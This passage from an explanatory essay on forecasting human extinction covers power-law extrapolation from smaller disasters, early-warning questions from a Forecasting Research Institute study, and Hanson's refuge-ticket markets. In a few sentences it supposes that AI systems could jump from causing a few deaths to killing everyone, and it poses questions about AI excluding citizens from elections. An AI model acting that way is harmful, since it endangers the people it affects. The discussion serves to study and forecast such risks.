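But somebody still has to judge how often a near miss becomes a hit. For meteors, geometry provides a good estimate. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a disc with that radius has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. About one in 3,600 of the objects that pass within the Moon's distance should therefore hit the Earth, or slightly more because gravity pulls them in. Nobody can do a similar calculation for wars. Two traders may both expect one such war every 20 years, while one thinks that 1 in 10 would end in extinction and the other thinks that 1 in 10,000 would. Their estimates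 of the extinction risk differ by a factor of a thousand, but they have almost no reason to trade with each other.

Near misses could lead forecasters to overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction. A rise in near misses may mean that the world is becoming more dangerous, or that people have become better at stopping accidents before they turn into disasters. Near misses can also become rarer while the risk of extinction grows. For example, Hanson (2007) points out in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that letting countries have nuclear weapons can discourage small wars but encourage large ones.

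### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Hanson's chapter also describes a way to estimate the frequency of huge disasters from the record of smaller ones. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event with a severity above s roughly follows a power law:

P(severity above s) = k × s^(−α)

Here k sets how common the disasters are overall, and α sets how quickly they become rarer as they get worse. For deaths in wars, α is about 0.41, so wars that kill at least ten times as many people are only 2.6 times rarer. For deaths in floods, α is 1.35, so floods that kill at least ten times as many people are 22 times rarer. When α is below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the largest events.

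An organiser could estimate k and α from forecasts that survivors can score. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance to a war that kills at least a million people in the next ten years, and 8% to one that kills at least 10 million. α is then 0.40, and extrapolating to 8 billion deaths gives a 0.56% chance of a war severe enough to kill everyone. Lowering the second forecast by two percentage points, to 6%, would cut that estimate by about two-thirds, to 0.18%.

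The larger problem is what happens at the end of the line, where the formula starts to predict more deaths than there are people. Hanson compares two assumptions, using a curve fitted to war deaths:

- **A hard cutoff.** A disaster of severity S kills S people, or everybody if S is larger than the world population. The chance of an event that kills everyone is then about 1 in 1,000 a year.
- **A soft cutoff.** The number of deaths, D, satisfies 1/D = 1/S + 1/T, where T is the world population. A disaster with S equal to T kills half of humanity, and one nine times as severe kills 90%. The chance that everyone dies is then less than 1 in 3 million a year.

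The soft cutoff makes sense if some people are much harder to kill than others because they live in remote places, have stored food or are unusually healthy. Hanson assumes that humanity needs at least 100 survivors living close together, and under the soft cutoff the chance that fewer than 100 people survive is about 1 in 500,000 a year. Over the 74 years to 2100, the hard cutoff implies a 7% chance of extinction and the soft one about 0.015%.

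Both assumptions fit the historical record equally well because, as Hanson acknowledges, it includes no disaster that killed most of humanity. A forecaster's accuracy on smaller wars can't show which assumption is right either. Hanson uses the power law only as a reference case, since statisticians disagree about how far such laws extend and whether another curve would fit better.

The method works worst for new dangers. Some people expect AI to go from causing a few deaths to killing everyone, with nothing in between. If they are right, people extrapolating from small AI disasters would see little cause for alarm until it was too late.

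### Early warning signs

Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, suggests betting on milestones that people will see well before any extreme outcome. Examples include how much money research into safe AI will receive by a certain year, and whether a parliament will debate the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. People could also bet on technology trends, such as the resolution of brain scans, but Fox warns that these may have little to do with the futures he has in mind. A milestone is useful only to the extent that reaching it should change someone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

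In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this for extinction from AI by 2100. Working for the Forecasting Research Institute, they interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled forecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees gave their probability of extinction and then named events that would change it a lot if they happened, usually by 2030, 2050 or 2070. They had to think each event at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier one had happened.

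The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise terms. One resolves as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country cause any of several kinds of exclusion, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight forecasters with strong records, all sceptical that AI will cause extinction, spent about a minute on each question, then later about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Both times, they estimated the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if the event happened.

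#### How they measured informativeness

McCaslin and colleagues measure how much a forecaster expects learning a question's answer to change her belief about extinction. For each possible answer, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her new belief from her old one. This equals the logarithmic score she would expect to gain on the extinction question, judging by her new belief, if she reported that belief instead of her old one. They average the gains for yes and no, weighted by her own probabilities for those answers, and divide the result by the gain she would expect from learning whether extinction will happen.

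For example, suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and a warning sign a 10% chance, and would raise the 1% to 5% if she saw the sign. To be consistent, she must lower it to 0.56% if she doesn't. By this measure, the question would resolve about 9.3% of her uncertainty about extinction. If she gave the sign only a 1% chance but would still move to 5% on seeing it, the figure would be about 0.75%. Asking about a dramatic event is therefore not very informative if forecasters are almost sure it won't happen.

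McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten, based on the eight sceptics' forecasts. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

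The platforms' users hadn't chosen their questions to be informative about extinction, so the result mainly shows that it helps to look for such questions deliberately. The samples were also tiny, and opinions varied so much that a single forecaster could raise a question's average a lot. For every question, at least one person expected to learn little or nothing.

#### What the answers can't check

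The measure depends entirely on what the forecasters believe about the link between the warning sign and extinction. In 2030, McCaslin and colleagues can check how well the forecasters predicted the signs themselves. But suppose a sign appears, and one forecaster moves from 1% to 5% while another moves from 1% to 50%. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which of them reacted correctly.

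McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters change their minds as they had predicted. This would show whether they understood their own views, but people can predict their reactions perfectly and still react too much or too little.

The reactions already differ between groups. On average, the sceptics thought that a yes on the question about exclusion by AI would multiply their probability of extinction by 13.4. In a group of 11 experts worried about AI, those who answered this question gave an average multiple of 1.9. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the sceptics started at an average of 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%, and a higher probability can be multiplied by less before it reaches 100%.

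Questions that resolve sooner also tend to be less informative. For the experts, the average question resolving by 2030 would reduce their uncertainty by only 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070. One of the later questions, on whether the world would still lack an AGI that meets certain safety criteria by 2070, reached almost 15%. But survival-only scoring distorts forecasts on the later questions more, because people who expect AI to cause extinction before 2050 expect nobody to be around to see the answers.

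McCaslin and colleagues paid a fixed sum for completing the longer survey, so the sceptics and experts had no financial reason to lower their estimates towards zero. The estimates of the link could be too high or too low.

### Tickets to a shelter

A refuge ticket is a tradable right to a place in a disaster shelter on a given date, so it could save its holder's life. In *Refuge Markets*, Robin Hanson looked for an asset that people could trade in advance and that would hold its value until as near the end of the world as possible.

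He later gave a more detailed design in *Compare Refuge, Resort*. The shelters would be underground, some near transport hubs. One might be under a cheap airport hotel, for example. It could hold 36 people with air, water, food and power for four years, and would cost $2 million, or less than $14,000 per person per year. On the date of her ticket, the holder would go to the hotel, and staff would take her down to the shelter. If a disaster began, experts on site would seal the doors and decide when to reopen them.

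A trader who expects 2040 to be dangerous can buy tickets now for a place in a shelter that year. She can sell them at a profit if other people become more worried, or use one herself if they don't. Unlike a "yes" share on extinction, a ticket is worth the most when the disaster happens.

#### Why each shelter needs a resort

The price of a refuge ticket also depends on interest rates, people's wealth and the local economy. To remove these effects, Hanson would also sell tickets to a resort that is about as comfortable as the refuge but offers little protection. A subsidised market maker would exchange one kind of ticket for the other, and the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would indicate the risk of disaster.

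In a simple model, that number is

ratio = 1 + (h × g × V) / v

where h is the chance of a disaster during the stay, g is how much the shelter raises the holder's chance of surviving it, V is what survival is worth to her, and v is what an ordinary stay is worth. Suppose h is 0.1%, g is 50%, V is $1 million and v is $500. The refuge ticket is worth $1,000 and the resort ticket $500, so the ratio is 2. If the stay is ten years away and her discount factor is 0.6, the tickets are worth $600 and $300 today, and the ratio is still 2. Greater wealth also cancels out if it raises V and v by the same proportion.

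Both tickets become worthless if humanity dies out before their date, so the ratio reflects the danger only in worlds that survive until then. Tickets for successive dates avoid this problem. If traders put the chance of disaster in each week at 0.01%, given that the world had survived to that week, the chance over ten years would be about 5.1%.

However, the resort ticket can't remove V or g. If survival is worth $5 million to the holder instead of $1 million, a ratio of 2 implies a weekly risk of 0.02% instead of 0.1%. A commenter on the proposal objected that the price would depend on the world ending "plus a lot of other stuff", and that any estimate would be biased unless traders could price all of it separately.

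#### Comparing policies

Hanson's main use for the tickets needs less of this information. Suppose a government is considering a geo-engineering programme. The organiser could sell some refuge and resort tickets that are valid only if the programme begins by a certain date, and others valid only if it doesn't. If a refuge ticket costs 1.5 resort tickets with the programme and 2 without it, the extra that people pay for protection is half as large with the programme. If g, V and v are the same in both cases, the risk of disaster is also half as large, and the organiser doesn't need to know their values.

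The comparison could still mislead him if the government would start the programme only in an emergency. Tickets conditional on the programme might then be expensive because of the emergency, even if the programme reduced the danger.

#### Access, confiscation and useless shelters

Fox objects that the tickets are relevant only to disasters in which a shelter helps, the holder has time to reach it, and people still honour tickets. The design partly deals with the second condition, because somebody whose ticket is for this week is already on site. For holders who can't get there, Hanson suggests selling several tickets for each place, ranked by priority, so that if the first-priority holder doesn't arrive, the place goes to the second, and so on. The total price of the tickets for a place should then depend less on the risk that any one holder fails to arrive.

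A commenter on the first version doubted that anyone would honour the tickets. He wrote that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, those in power would confiscate the tickets, and judges might no longer enforce the contracts. Hanson replied that useful prices require only a substantial chance that staff will honour the tickets. Comparisons between policies go wrong only if that chance depends on the policy.

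This reply works for comparisons. If traders think tickets have a 30% chance of being honoured, the extra amounts in the geo-engineering example shrink from 0.5 and 1 to 0.15 and 0.3, and the first is still half the second. But Hanson also asked which policies could plausibly affect that chance, and an emergency-powers law that let officials seize shelters is one. Tickets conditional on such a law would be cheaper, so their prices would make the law look safer than it was. The reply also doesn't fix the estimate of the risk itself, which would be less than a third of the true figure if the organiser assumed that staff would honour every ticket.

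The objection about disasters that no shelter can withstand is harder to answer. For such disasters g is zero, so a trader certain that one was coming would pay no more for a refuge ticket than for a resort ticket. Hanson proposed building several levels of refuge, so that the price differences between them would show how severe a disaster traders expected. But the prices still can't reflect the risk of disasters that even the strongest shelter couldn't withstand. They could also overstate the risk of extinction, because they reflect disasters that would kill many people near the shelter but leave most of humanity alive.

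Ticket sales wouldn't cover the cost of the shelters. Hanson expected other people to subsidise the shelters for the information and for humanity's improved chance of survival. The shelters would improve that chance even if nobody interpreted the prices correctly.
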